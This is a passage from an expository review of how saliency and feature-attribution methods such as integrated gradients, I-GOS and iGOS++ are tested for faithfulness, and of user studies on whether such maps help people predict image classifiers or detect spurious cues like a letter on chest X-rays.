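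In their illustration, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78 and an empty input a score of 0.50. The explanation consists of the words "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, the score is 0.72, so these two words preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 difference, or 79%. With the other words replaced by words from unrelated examples, the score is 0.61, and the two words preserve only 39%. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%.

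Some real differences were much larger. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, explanations based on attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6%, which is worse than chance, with replacement. Changing the intervention moved 5 of 28 combinations of model and task across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. Neither intervention always gave the higher win rate. On long film reviews, replacement usually did, perhaps because deleting most of a long text leaves very little that resembles a review.

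With deletion, explanations did worse than random tokens in 18 of 56 English tests, which raw scores alone would not have shown. Most of these failures involved gradient explanations. Some gradient explanations ranked words such as "a" above the adjectives that expressed the opinion.

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness depends on the intervention. A more cautious reading is that each intervention tests something different about the model, and that some of the results also reflect damage to the input. Either way, a result deserves more confidence if it holds under both deletion and replacement. For example, Qwen 2.5's win rate on the same sentence task was about 77% with each intervention.

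## Other tests of faithfulness and the limits of a single map

Deletion and insertion tests change the image and leave the network alone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead kept the image the same, damaged the network and checked whether the map changed. A map that looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned cannot help anyone find out what the network learned.

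### Scrambling the weights or the labels

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) with random ones, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output, and made a new map at each stage. For the image classifier Inception v3, this took 17 stages. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

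Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same in the weight test, whichever layers were randomized. This is strong evidence against using guided backpropagation to find a network's faults, and it fits the earlier mathematical finding that the method partly reconstructs the image.

The results for integrated gradients were mixed. In its map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the weights in several blocks had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the maps, which shows how similarly they order the pixels. When they ignored the signs of the attributions, the maps remained similar, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. In the label test, many signs also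 changed, but a handwritten digit was still easy to recognise in the map. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a genuine explanation.

### Why the object stays visible

The cause is the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula for integrated gradients, which depends on the photograph and the baseline but not on the network. In a linear network, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the attribution is exactly wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), with wᵢ the weight of pixel i. Take an image with two bright pixels and two dim ones, a black baseline, and two sets of weights:

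| Pixel value | Trained weight | Attribution | Random weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 10 | −0.3 | −3 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Both maps highlight the two bright pixels. The rank correlation between them is 0.6 if signs are ignored and −0.2 if they are kept, so whether the maps look related depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect when they multiplied one image by different sets of random numbers. The image's structure dominated the results, especially in images that are mostly black.

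Researchers disagreed about what this proves. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a shorter paper by Adebayo and colleagues, had concluded that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by measurement. Sundararajan and Taly responded with *A Note about* (2018). They randomised a digit classifier layer by layer and printed the sum of the attributions under each map. By completeness, this sum follows the difference between the network's scores for the digit and for the black baseline, so it reflects changes in the score that may not be visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues had rescaled every map to the same range, which removes this information. They acknowledge this in the longer paper, but reply that the sum is not usually visible in a picture and so does not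 affect how people see it.

The baseline matters here too. Most of a digit image is black, like the baseline, so two maps will both be zero over most of their area regardless of what the networks have learned.

Integrated gradients does respond to the weights, then, but a person looking at the usual one-colour overlay may not notice. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and also found this response. The rank correlation for integrated gradients was close to zero once the last layer was random, and stayed there. In newer work, the result still depends on how similarity is measured. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new type of transformer and found more similarity with Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, than with rank correlation. Showing positive and negative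 attributions in different colours would help people see the effect of the weights, as would making a second map from an untrained copy of the network, which takes little extra work.

Even a plain gradient can trace the outlines of objects in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with a single layer of small filters. Inside a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so all the pixels have the same gradient. The pattern of active ReLUs changes at an edge, so the gradient changes there too. The outline of a bird in a map is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about birds.

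Passing these tests proves little, because a program that ignored the network and printed fresh random noise each time would pass both. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) likewise states that a failed check reveals a problem, but a successful one is not enough for full trust.

### The same tests on iGOS++

Khorram and colleagues ran both tests on iGOS++. In the weight test, randomising even one layer brought the class score close to zero. The search then had almost no score left to lower, so it returned its starting mask, which hides nothing. Khorram and colleagues count this as a pass because the mask differs from the one for the trained network.

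This pass is weak evidence that the mask depends on what the network has learned, because the mask changed only when the score collapsed. A program that outlines the largest object whenever the network is confident, and otherwise returns a blank mask, would pass in the same way, although its outlines have nothing to do with how the network classifies the image. A fairer test might use the mask for whichever class the scrambled network scores highest, after rescaling the score so that it has room to fall.

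The label test partly avoids this difficulty, because a network can be confident about images whose random labels it has memorised. Khorram and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple pictures of clothing, first with the correct labels and then with random ones. The masks looked clearly different, but the paper shows only a handful of pictures and doesn't measure how similar the masks are. The original study warned against judging maps by eye.

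### The pointing game

Qi and colleagues also tested I-GOS with the pointing game, which checks whether a map's brightest point falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. They used 2,000 images each from MSCOCO and PASCAL VOC, two collections of everyday photographs. I-GOS beat every method in the comparison except RISE, and did much better than the older mask method. The comparison is rough because they ran only I-GOS and the older mask method themselves and took the other results from Petsiuk and colleagues. They suggest that RISE may be good at the pointing game even though its maps are too diffuse to do well on deletion and insertion.

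They put this result in a supplement and, like Petsiuk and colleagues, object to the test because a network may recognise an object partly from its background. Khorram and colleagues left the game out of their evaluation of iGOS++, partly because its results agree poorly with those of other tests.

The pointing game checks only whether one point from the saliency map falls inside a box around the object. It ignores the rest of the map, and an object detector with no access to the classifier would get a perfect score. If an object fills 60% of the picture, a random point scores a hit 60% of the time. The pointing game therefore measures plausibility, and is evidence of faithfulness only when there is independent reason to think that the network used the object.

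One way to get such a reason is to build the images for the purpose. Fresz and colleagues arrange four photographs in a square, two of the class to be explained and two of other classes, and check which of them the map highlights. If the positive attributions add up to 6 on the two correct photographs and 2 on the others, the map's precision is 6/8, or 75%. For integrated gradients they also count negative attributions, which should fall on the other two photographs. The test assumes that the evidence for a class lies mainly in photographs of that class. This is more reasonable than assuming that it lies inside a box, since the network may use the background of a cat photograph as well as the cat. But a map can highlight the right photograph and still mark the wrong things in it. Fresz and colleagues also ask whether such a test ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next,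 as it must if it is to help anyone choose between them.

### What attributions cannot settle

Suppose a bank's model rejects someone's loan application, and the applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine whether attributions can answer questions like this, about how the output changes when one feature changes somewhat and the others stay the same. They prove that integrated gradients and SHAP may do no better than guessing.

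The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. A black image normally does.
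- The possible models include functions that behave in any given way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough for this.

An example with one feature shows most of the proof. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user asks what happens between 0.9 and 1.1. All three functions below equal 1 at the input, and each is linear from the baseline to 0.9.

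| Function between 0.9 and 1.1 | Value at the baseline | Attribution | Effect of raising the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | Score rises |
| 2 − x | 0 | 1 | Score falls |
| x | 3 | −2 | Score rises |

With only one feature, completeness means the attribution must equal the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. The first two functions have the same attribution but respond to the change in opposite ways. The first and third respond identically, but one has a positive attribution and the other a negative one. Because the score at the baseline can be anything, any attribution can go with any behaviour near the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

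Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a user who must decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the attributions alone. Whatever rule the user follows, their worst success rate over all models that rise and their worst over all models that fall cannot add up to more than 1, which is the total they would get by tossing a coin.

For this kind of question, the plain gradient is correct if the change is small enough, even though it looked poor in the saturation example. Integrated gradients can be wrong however small the change, because its result still depends on how the function behaves along the path from a distant baseline to the input.

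The theorem describes a worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that real networks can behave this way. First, they consider the simple functions axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

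Second, they ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. For each, they trained ten networks, took 20 examples, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then used the attributions to infer which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

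The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because each test examined only a single pixel. People usually use a heatmap to learn about a region, such as an animal or a shadow on a lung, and averaging over a region may remove some of the noise. But the theorem also applies to groups of features, so we can't assume that averaging will help.

People do read attributions in the way the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Near-zero values do not justify that conclusion on their own. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which SHAP assigns a score of 0 to the only relevant feature and nonzero scores to the irrelevant ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are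 strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models.

### Asking the network directly

What remains possible is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works, and how many runs it takes, if there is a limit L on how steep the model can be. The user picks n random values of the feature within a distance δ and checks whether the output changes. If the model ignores the feature, the test never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in that range, the test notices with a probability of at least

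1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the fraction is 0.4, so five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, such as those under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate about 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%. This general test is impractical for a whole region of a photograph, but most users have a narrower question. Someone who wants to know whether blurring the watermark changes the diagnosis needs only one extra run.

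I-GOS and iGOS++ are neither complete nor linear, so the theorems do not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues list both among the methods that often work better in practice but lack a mathematical proof of reliability. I-GOS and iGOS++ masks show only how the model's output changes when the marked region is blurred.

### More than one sufficient region

A map can leave out something important even when it is right about everything it marks. As in the photograph of two sheep, one of two regions may be enough to preserve a prediction, even though destroying the prediction requires hiding both.

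Giving every region a number does not solve this. Suppose that an image has four patches, A, B, C and D, each with the value 1 if it is visible and 0 if not, and consider two networks:

- AB + CD − ABCD, which recognises the object from A and B together, or from C and D together;
- AC + BD − ABCD, which recognises it from A and C together, or from B and D together.

At position α on the path from an empty image to the full one, every patch has the value α, and the gradient for each patch is α − α³ in both networks. Averaged over the path, this gives each patch an attribution of ½ − ¼ = ¼. The two maps are therefore identical, even though A and B alone are enough for the first network and useless to the second.

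Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often real photographs have several sufficient regions. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the confidence of VGGNet, an older classifier, when the rest of the image was blacked out. A set counted only if no smaller part of it met the same threshold. Their beam search kept up to 15 combinations of patches at each step.

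Beam search found a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, at most a fifth of the picture, for about 80% of the images. When Grad-CAM or I-GOS chose the patches, ten were enough for only about 50%. Beam search and I-GOS have different aims, which may explain part of the gap, but for roughly three images in ten these maps missed a small region that was sufficient.

The number of separate regions in a typical image is much less clear, because the published counts conflict. For the widest search, with no patch shared between regions, one table gives an average of 1.87 regions per image and 2 as the most common number. In another table, 79% of images have one region, 15% have two, 2% have three and 1% have four, which implies an average of about 1.2 and a most common number of 1. The missing 3% of images cannot explain the difference, because they would need more than 20 separate regions each,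 which would also push the variance far above the reported 1.01. The tables also conflict when regions may share one patch, since the most common number is 3 in the first table, but 59% of images have only one region in the second.

The conclusion that images have about two separate explanations on average is therefore unreliable. On the lower figures, about 18% of images have at least two, though the true share may be higher because the search does not try every combination. A single map is therefore sometimes incomplete, but these figures don't show that it usually is.

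Shitole and colleagues present their results as structured attention graphs, which show several sufficient regions and how the confidence falls as patches are removed from each. One graph shows why VGGNet labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". A fence on the shore looked like a cart, and its reflection in the water looked like another part of the cart. VGGNet's confidence in the label was 52% with the fence alone and more than 83% with the fence and its reflection, but the reflection alone was not enough. A heatmap could highlight both areas without showing that the reflection mattered only when the fence was present.

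### Which question the map answers

Several of these disagreements come from treating different questions as one. Sarpong and Commey point out that each design choice in an attribution method settles part of the question. The baseline sets what the input is compared with, and the random samples in a method such as LIME determine which changes count as small. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, apply the same idea to what the user wants explained. A user may ask "why husky?", "why husky and not shih-tzu?" or, more broadly, "why dog?". A map that highlights the texture of the fur may answer the second question well and the third poorly. Elisha and colleagues argue that a map can be judged only against the question being asked, and that the standard tests cover only questions of the first kind.

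Integrated gradients can easily be used to explain why a model favors one class over another. Because the method is linear, the map for the difference between two scores is the difference between their maps. Suppose the body of the dog contributes 5 to the score for "husky" and 5 to the score for "shih-tzu", while the fur contributes 4 and 1. The body matters most in the map for "husky", but in the map for "husky and not shih-tzu" it gets 0 and the fur gets 3. Maps from a mask method can't be subtracted this way, so the method would have to repeat its search with the difference as the score to lower.

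A map of a class's probability is already partly contrastive, because that probability also rises when the scores of rival classes fall. If "husky" and "shih-tzu" are the only serious candidates, the gradient of the "husky" probability points in the same direction as the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores. Users who switch from raw scores to probabilities therefore change what the map explains, often without meaning to.

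Elisha and colleagues propose four new deletion tests. Three cover contrasts between two classes, between a class and the rest of its group, and between two groups, and the fourth covers a group on its own. They took the groups from WordNet, a dictionary that sorts words by meaning, so sports cars, cabs and limousines all count as cars. Integrated gradients came last of five methods on all four tests, for both convolutional networks. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it scored 13.5 on the contrast between two classes, against 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 25.1 for the top-scoring method, Iterated Integrated Attributions, which also integrates over the network's inner layers. Three of the four researchers had helped develop the top-scoring method. On the ordinary deletion test, integrated gradients did better than SHAP.

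The contrast test can also give a good score to a map that marks irrelevant pixels. For an image that the network labels A, with B as the runner-up, the test blacks out the pixels that the map marks as favouring B over A, then measures how far the probability of A stays above that of B. A larger gap counts as a better map, but the gap is already large before any pixels are blacked out. If A starts at 0.7 and B at 0.2, a map that marks only empty sky may leave the gap at 0.5 and score well, although the sky does not help distinguish the two classes. Integrated gradients marks scattered pixels, and blacking them out is likely to damage the evidence for A as well, which lowers the score whether or not those pixels favour B.

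## Do the maps help people predict a model or find its faults?

Researchers measure a map's usefulness for a task by counting how often people who see it correctly predict the model's output or recognise that the model has a fault. The computed tests of faithfulness don't involve people.

### The direct test of I-GOS

Shitole and colleagues tested I-GOS in this way when they evaluated their structured attention graphs, which show several sufficient regions of one photograph. They randomly assigned 60 engineering students to use I-GOS maps, Grad-CAM maps or the graphs. Each student answered ten questions about ten ImageNet photographs. Each question showed a photograph, the class the network had given it and two copies with different parts hidden. Students chose the copy they thought the network would be more likely to put in the same class. They answered first without an explanation and then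 again with one, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

| Explanation | Mean correct answers out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| I-GOS | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 | 1.7 |

Tossing a coin for every answer would give an average score of 5. With about 20 students per group and the spread of scores in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the I-GOS mean is roughly 4.8 to 6.0, so the result is compatible with guessing. The individual scores also look compatible with guessing. Among 40 people tossing coins, about two would get at least 8 answers right, and none of the students with a heatmap did.

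Li reports that the students averaged 57% accuracy without any explanation, and that both heatmaps lowered accuracy slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

Students who used I-GOS or Grad-CAM were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to check. Students with graphs were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

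### Why the graph did better

Suppose a network can recognise a dog from its head alone or from its body alone, and the I-GOS map marks only the head. One copy of the photograph hides the body and half of the head, and another hides only the head. Someone who trusts the map will expect the network to be more confident about the first copy, but it would be more confident about the second. Li suspects the heatmaps misled students in this way, by drawing their attention to a single region.

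The choice of photographs made this more likely. Li says that the test used images with several regions that were each sufficient for the prediction, and such images are probably a minority in ImageNet. The result is therefore weak evidence about photographs in which the prediction depends on a single region, where an I-GOS mask might help more.

The graph was also well suited to the questions, which were about other partly hidden versions of the same photograph. It gives the network's confidence for smaller versions of each sufficient region, so a student could look for a similar version and read off the confidence. A student with a heatmap had to work out from the colours how the patches combine.

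Finally, students could click on one of the two copies to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. The heatmap groups had no such aid. Shitole and colleagues tested two simpler graphs with 40 more students. Half used a graph without the clicking, and the other half could click but saw only the sufficient regions, without the smaller versions. Both groups scored significantly lower than those with the full graph.

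Li reports accuracy of 66% without the highlighting and 86% with it. On these figures, the highlighting accounted for well over half of the graph's lead over I-GOS. The graph without clicking still beat I-GOS (p = 0.0012). But Li mentions that an early version did no better than no explanation, though people spent 140% more time on it. The final version took students about 70% longer than a heatmap.

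A fairer comparison would give I-GOS users a similar aid, such as a display of how much of the marked region each copy preserves. That would remove the disadvantage in presentation, but it would not help with regions the map leaves out.

### Learning how a model behaves

In the test of I-GOS, the explanation and the question concerned the same photograph. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can learn something from maps and apply it to new images. The study collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. About 240 people for each of three tasks passed the checks for attention and understanding.

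Each person went through three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, a saliency map for each image. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps. Colin and colleagues hid the maps at this stage because a map can reveal the model's answer. If a method coloured its maps red for one class and blue for the other, people could predict the model perfectly without learning anything about how it works.

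The usefulness score is the accuracy of people who trained with maps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them, combined over the three rounds. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

The tasks covered three reasons for wanting an explanation:

- Finding a bias. The model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues had built.
- Learning a strategy from the model. It sorted leaves into two plant families that untrained people cannot tell apart by shape.
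- Understanding errors. ResNet50 often confuses red foxes with kit foxes, a smaller species.

In both animal tasks, the model was wrong on half of the images, so a person who simply named the animal would predict the model's answer correctly only half of the time.

The table gives the usefulness scores. A dagger marks a statistically significant improvement over no map.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
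|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Covering one patch at a time | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Eye-catching areas, model ignored | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Integrated gradients significantly improved average accuracy only on the leaves, from 75% without its maps to 83% with them (p = 0.03). On huskies and wolves the gain was slightly larger, from 62% to 71%, but not statistically significant. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of that size. On the foxes, people did about equally well with and without the maps.

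The maps in the last row are a control. They mark whatever stands out in the photograph, without using the model. They did not help, so the gains in the other rows don't come merely from having an extra picture to look at.

Grad-CAM did best on huskies and wolves, where the cue was a large area of background. Gradient maps did best on the leaves, where the model seemed to use the veins or the edge of the leaf. Colin and colleagues suggest that each method suits features of a certain size. This seems plausible, and it means a method's success on one task is a poor predictor of its success on another.

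When Li's group asked non-experts to tell apart five similar kinds of seagull, explanations raised their accuracy from 56% to 72%. But each image's explanation consisted of several heatmaps, one for each feature that a second network had extracted, and the participants were identifying birds rather than predicting what a model would do.

None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues argue that a map shows which parts of an image the model uses but not which features of those parts matter. If the maps for both species mark the ears, a person still doesn't know whether the model uses their length, shape or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked. The similarity was high on the foxes for every method, and Colin and colleagues propose that maps stop helping when similarity is above a certain level.

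Integrated gradients does not fit this proposal well. Its marked regions were more similar on the leaves (0.411) than on the foxes (0.388), but the method helped only on the leaves. The distinction between where and what still seems right, but this similarity measure does not fully capture it.

### Better faithfulness scores, no better predictions

Colin and colleagues also tested whether three computed measures of faithfulness, deletion, insertion and μFidelity, predict how useful a method is to people. μFidelity measures how well the attributions of random groups of pixels match the drop in the model's score when those pixels are removed. None of the three predicted usefulness well. The relationship with deletion was weak and possibly negative, since some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful.

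A likely reason is that maps of scattered pixels score well on the deletion metric but are hard for people to interpret. The simplest maps, measured by how well they compressed as image files, were the most useful for huskies and wolves, but there was no clear pattern for the leaves.

This is limited evidence for a general claim. Each task compared only six methods, and the fox task adds little because no method helped there. The scores are also imperfect measures of faithfulness, so a truly faithful map might be more useful than these results suggest. But the results show that people should not assume a method with a better deletion or insertion score will help them learn more about a model.

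That matters for I-GOS and iGOS++ because the published evidence for them consists largely of deletion and insertion scores. On coarse maps, I-GOS scores slightly better than Grad-CAM on both, yet the students in Shitole and colleagues' test did equally badly with either method. Colin and colleagues did not test a mask method.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

A model's mistakes are the most important thing to predict and seem to be the hardest for people. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network, so the results apply only indirectly to integrated gradients and I-GOS.

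For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples and the network's output for each. Six were correct detections, three were misses and three were false alarms. Half of the participants also saw maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph itself.

Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time and those without 55.1% (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra correct answer in 14. The maps did not make participants more confident, and showing participants the network's scores for each class had no significant effect.

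Participants had difficulty mostly because they overestimated the network. They expected it to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs (43%). They predicted 79% of its correct answers, 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses.

In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give higher accuracy figures for the network's errors, 49% for false alarms and 44% for misses. These appear to be for participants who saw maps, because they fit that group's overall accuracy. If so, the maps helped almost entirely on photographs the network got wrong, which is where people most need help, but participants who saw them were still right no more than half the time on those photographs.

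The maps also changed what people paid attention to. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84% of the features named by those with maps were things a map can mark, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, compared with 55% for those without maps. People without maps mentioned the background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may distract people from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the output but have no specific location in the picture.

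### The letter on the chest X-ray

The best-known success of iGOS++ was helping its developers find a fault in a medical classifier. Khorram and colleagues trained a network on 13,786 chest X-rays to distinguish healthy patients from patients with pneumonia or COVID-19. For a few images, the iGOS++ map highlighted a letter printed on the X-ray, such as an "R", instead of the lungs. A Grad-CAM map, with only 8 by 8 cells, was too coarse to single out the letter.

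They then tested whether the letter affected the prediction. In one example, they blurred the whole X-ray and restored only the 6% of pixels that iGOS++ ranked highest, which included the letter. The network classified the result as COVID-19 with 43% confidence, not much above the one third that an even split among three classes would give. In other examples, blurring the top 12% of pixels in the original X-ray changed the prediction from COVID-19 to another class.

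Those pixels included more than the letter, so Khorram and colleagues also tested the printed text alone. They took blurred X-rays that the network classified as healthy and restored only the text, which they located with a separate text detector. The network then classified the X-rays as COVID-19, including some from patients who had pneumonia. This is much stronger evidence than the map because it shows that the text alone can change the classification, at least when the rest of the image is blurred.

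They then removed the characters from all the X-rays, filled in the gaps and repeated the training.

| Measure (%) | Original X-rays | Characters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.19 | 95.93 |
| Precision | 95.75 | 95.70 |
| Recall | 91.85 | 94.49 |

Recall is the share of actual cases that the network finds, so it missed fewer patients, while precision hardly changed. Khorram and colleagues credit the improvement to fixing the fault. They may be right, but they removed the characters from the test images as well as the training images, so part of the gain could come from an easier test. Running each network on both versions of the test images would have separated the two effects. They also report only one result for each network, although recall can vary somewhat between training runs.

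The case shows that someone who knows the method well can use it to find a real fault, but not how often that happens or whether a person who only looked at the maps would have noticed the letter and understood why it mattered. Answering those questions requires a model with a known fault and participants who don't know about it.

### Do people notice a planted fault?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in image classifiers. In one test, scored by computer, they trained a network on pictures of birds against sky and dogs against bamboo. It learned the backgrounds so well that it classified pictures of sky and bamboo alone with 97% accuracy. Integrated gradients maps correctly highlighted mostly the background. Their similarity to an ideal background map was 0.70, on a scale where 1 means identical and random maps score almost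 zero.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings for three of the models:

| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
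| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same for the sound model and the one that relied on the background. With the other two kinds of map, ratings were two points lower for the faulty model, but some participants still recommended it. For every kind of map, most participants said it did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but many did not treat this as a reason to reject the model.

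They were much firmer about the model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. The maps would have been of little use here anyway, because in the computed tests the maps for mislabelled training images looked much like those from a network trained with the correct labels.

Everyone in this experiment saw maps, so we can't tell how people would have rated the models from the predictions alone. Most people also know something about dogs, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that participants might rely less on the predictions in a field they know nothing about.

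### Faults that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and two other researchers ran a larger experiment that included a group without explanations (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They warned only some participants that the model might rely on a spurious cue, meaning one with no real connection to the task.

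Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. The first kind was a saliency map made with SmoothGrad. The second was TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example pictures. The third listed the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table shows how strongly participants recommended each model, again as medians on a scale from 1 to 5.

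| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad maps lowered the model's rating from 4 to 3, so they may have made people more cautious. But adding a warning did not lower the rating further, and a 3 is the middle of the scale, which is not a clear enough signal for someone deciding whether to release a model.

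The researchers did not show participants integrated gradients maps, but they included the method in their computed tests. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which every image of one class had a hospital tag. They measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table shows the results for integrated gradients on images with the tag.

| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
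|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but on dog photographs they marked it almost as strongly when the network ignored it. One probable reason is the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which makes a bright tag stand out against a black baseline. A developer who sees a highlighted tag could therefore waste time trying to fix a fault that does not exist.

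The opposite mistake is also possible. When the cue was a blurred background rather than a tag or stripe, every saliency method in the study had trouble revealing it. Blur changes how a large area looks without adding an object that a viewer could recognise as out of place.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps for images without the tag, as a developer who didn't know about the tag might do. The integrated gradients maps from faulty and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' standard, so the fault seemed to leave a trace in the maps. But a developer usually has no sound copy of the network for comparison, and would not know that the faulty network's maps looked unusual.

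Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether a computer could detect such traces. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not, all on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of network it came from. They tested this classifier on heatmaps from networks it had not encountered, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

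When the cue was a vertical stripe, the classifier was right 83% of the time. Even on images without the stripe, it was right 90% of the time for images from the class that the stripe had accompanied and 69% of the time for other images. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps often contain a good deal of information about a model's faults that people cannot see.

This helps explain the poor results with people, but it does not yet give developers a practical tool. The researchers trained the second classifier on maps they had already labelled as faulty or sound, for one known cue at a time. A developer would need to know which fault to look for before doing the same.

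### Following a map with an experiment

Khorram and colleagues, who developed iGOS++, used their maps to find a real fault in a model, while most participants in the controlled experiments did not reject faulty models. The main difference is probably that the participants could only look at maps and give a rating, while Khorram and colleagues could use a map to form a suspicion and then test it by blurring and restoring parts of the X-ray.

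A developer can also measure how strongly the cue affects the model's predictions, using the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues define in their 2022 paper. The developer takes images that don't contain the cue and that the model doesn't assign to the suspected class, adds the cue, and calculates the share that the model now assigns to that class. For example, if a developer adds the letter "R" to 1,000 X-rays that the model classifies as healthy, and the model then classifies 900 of them as COVID-19, the score is 0.9. In their experiments, Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1.

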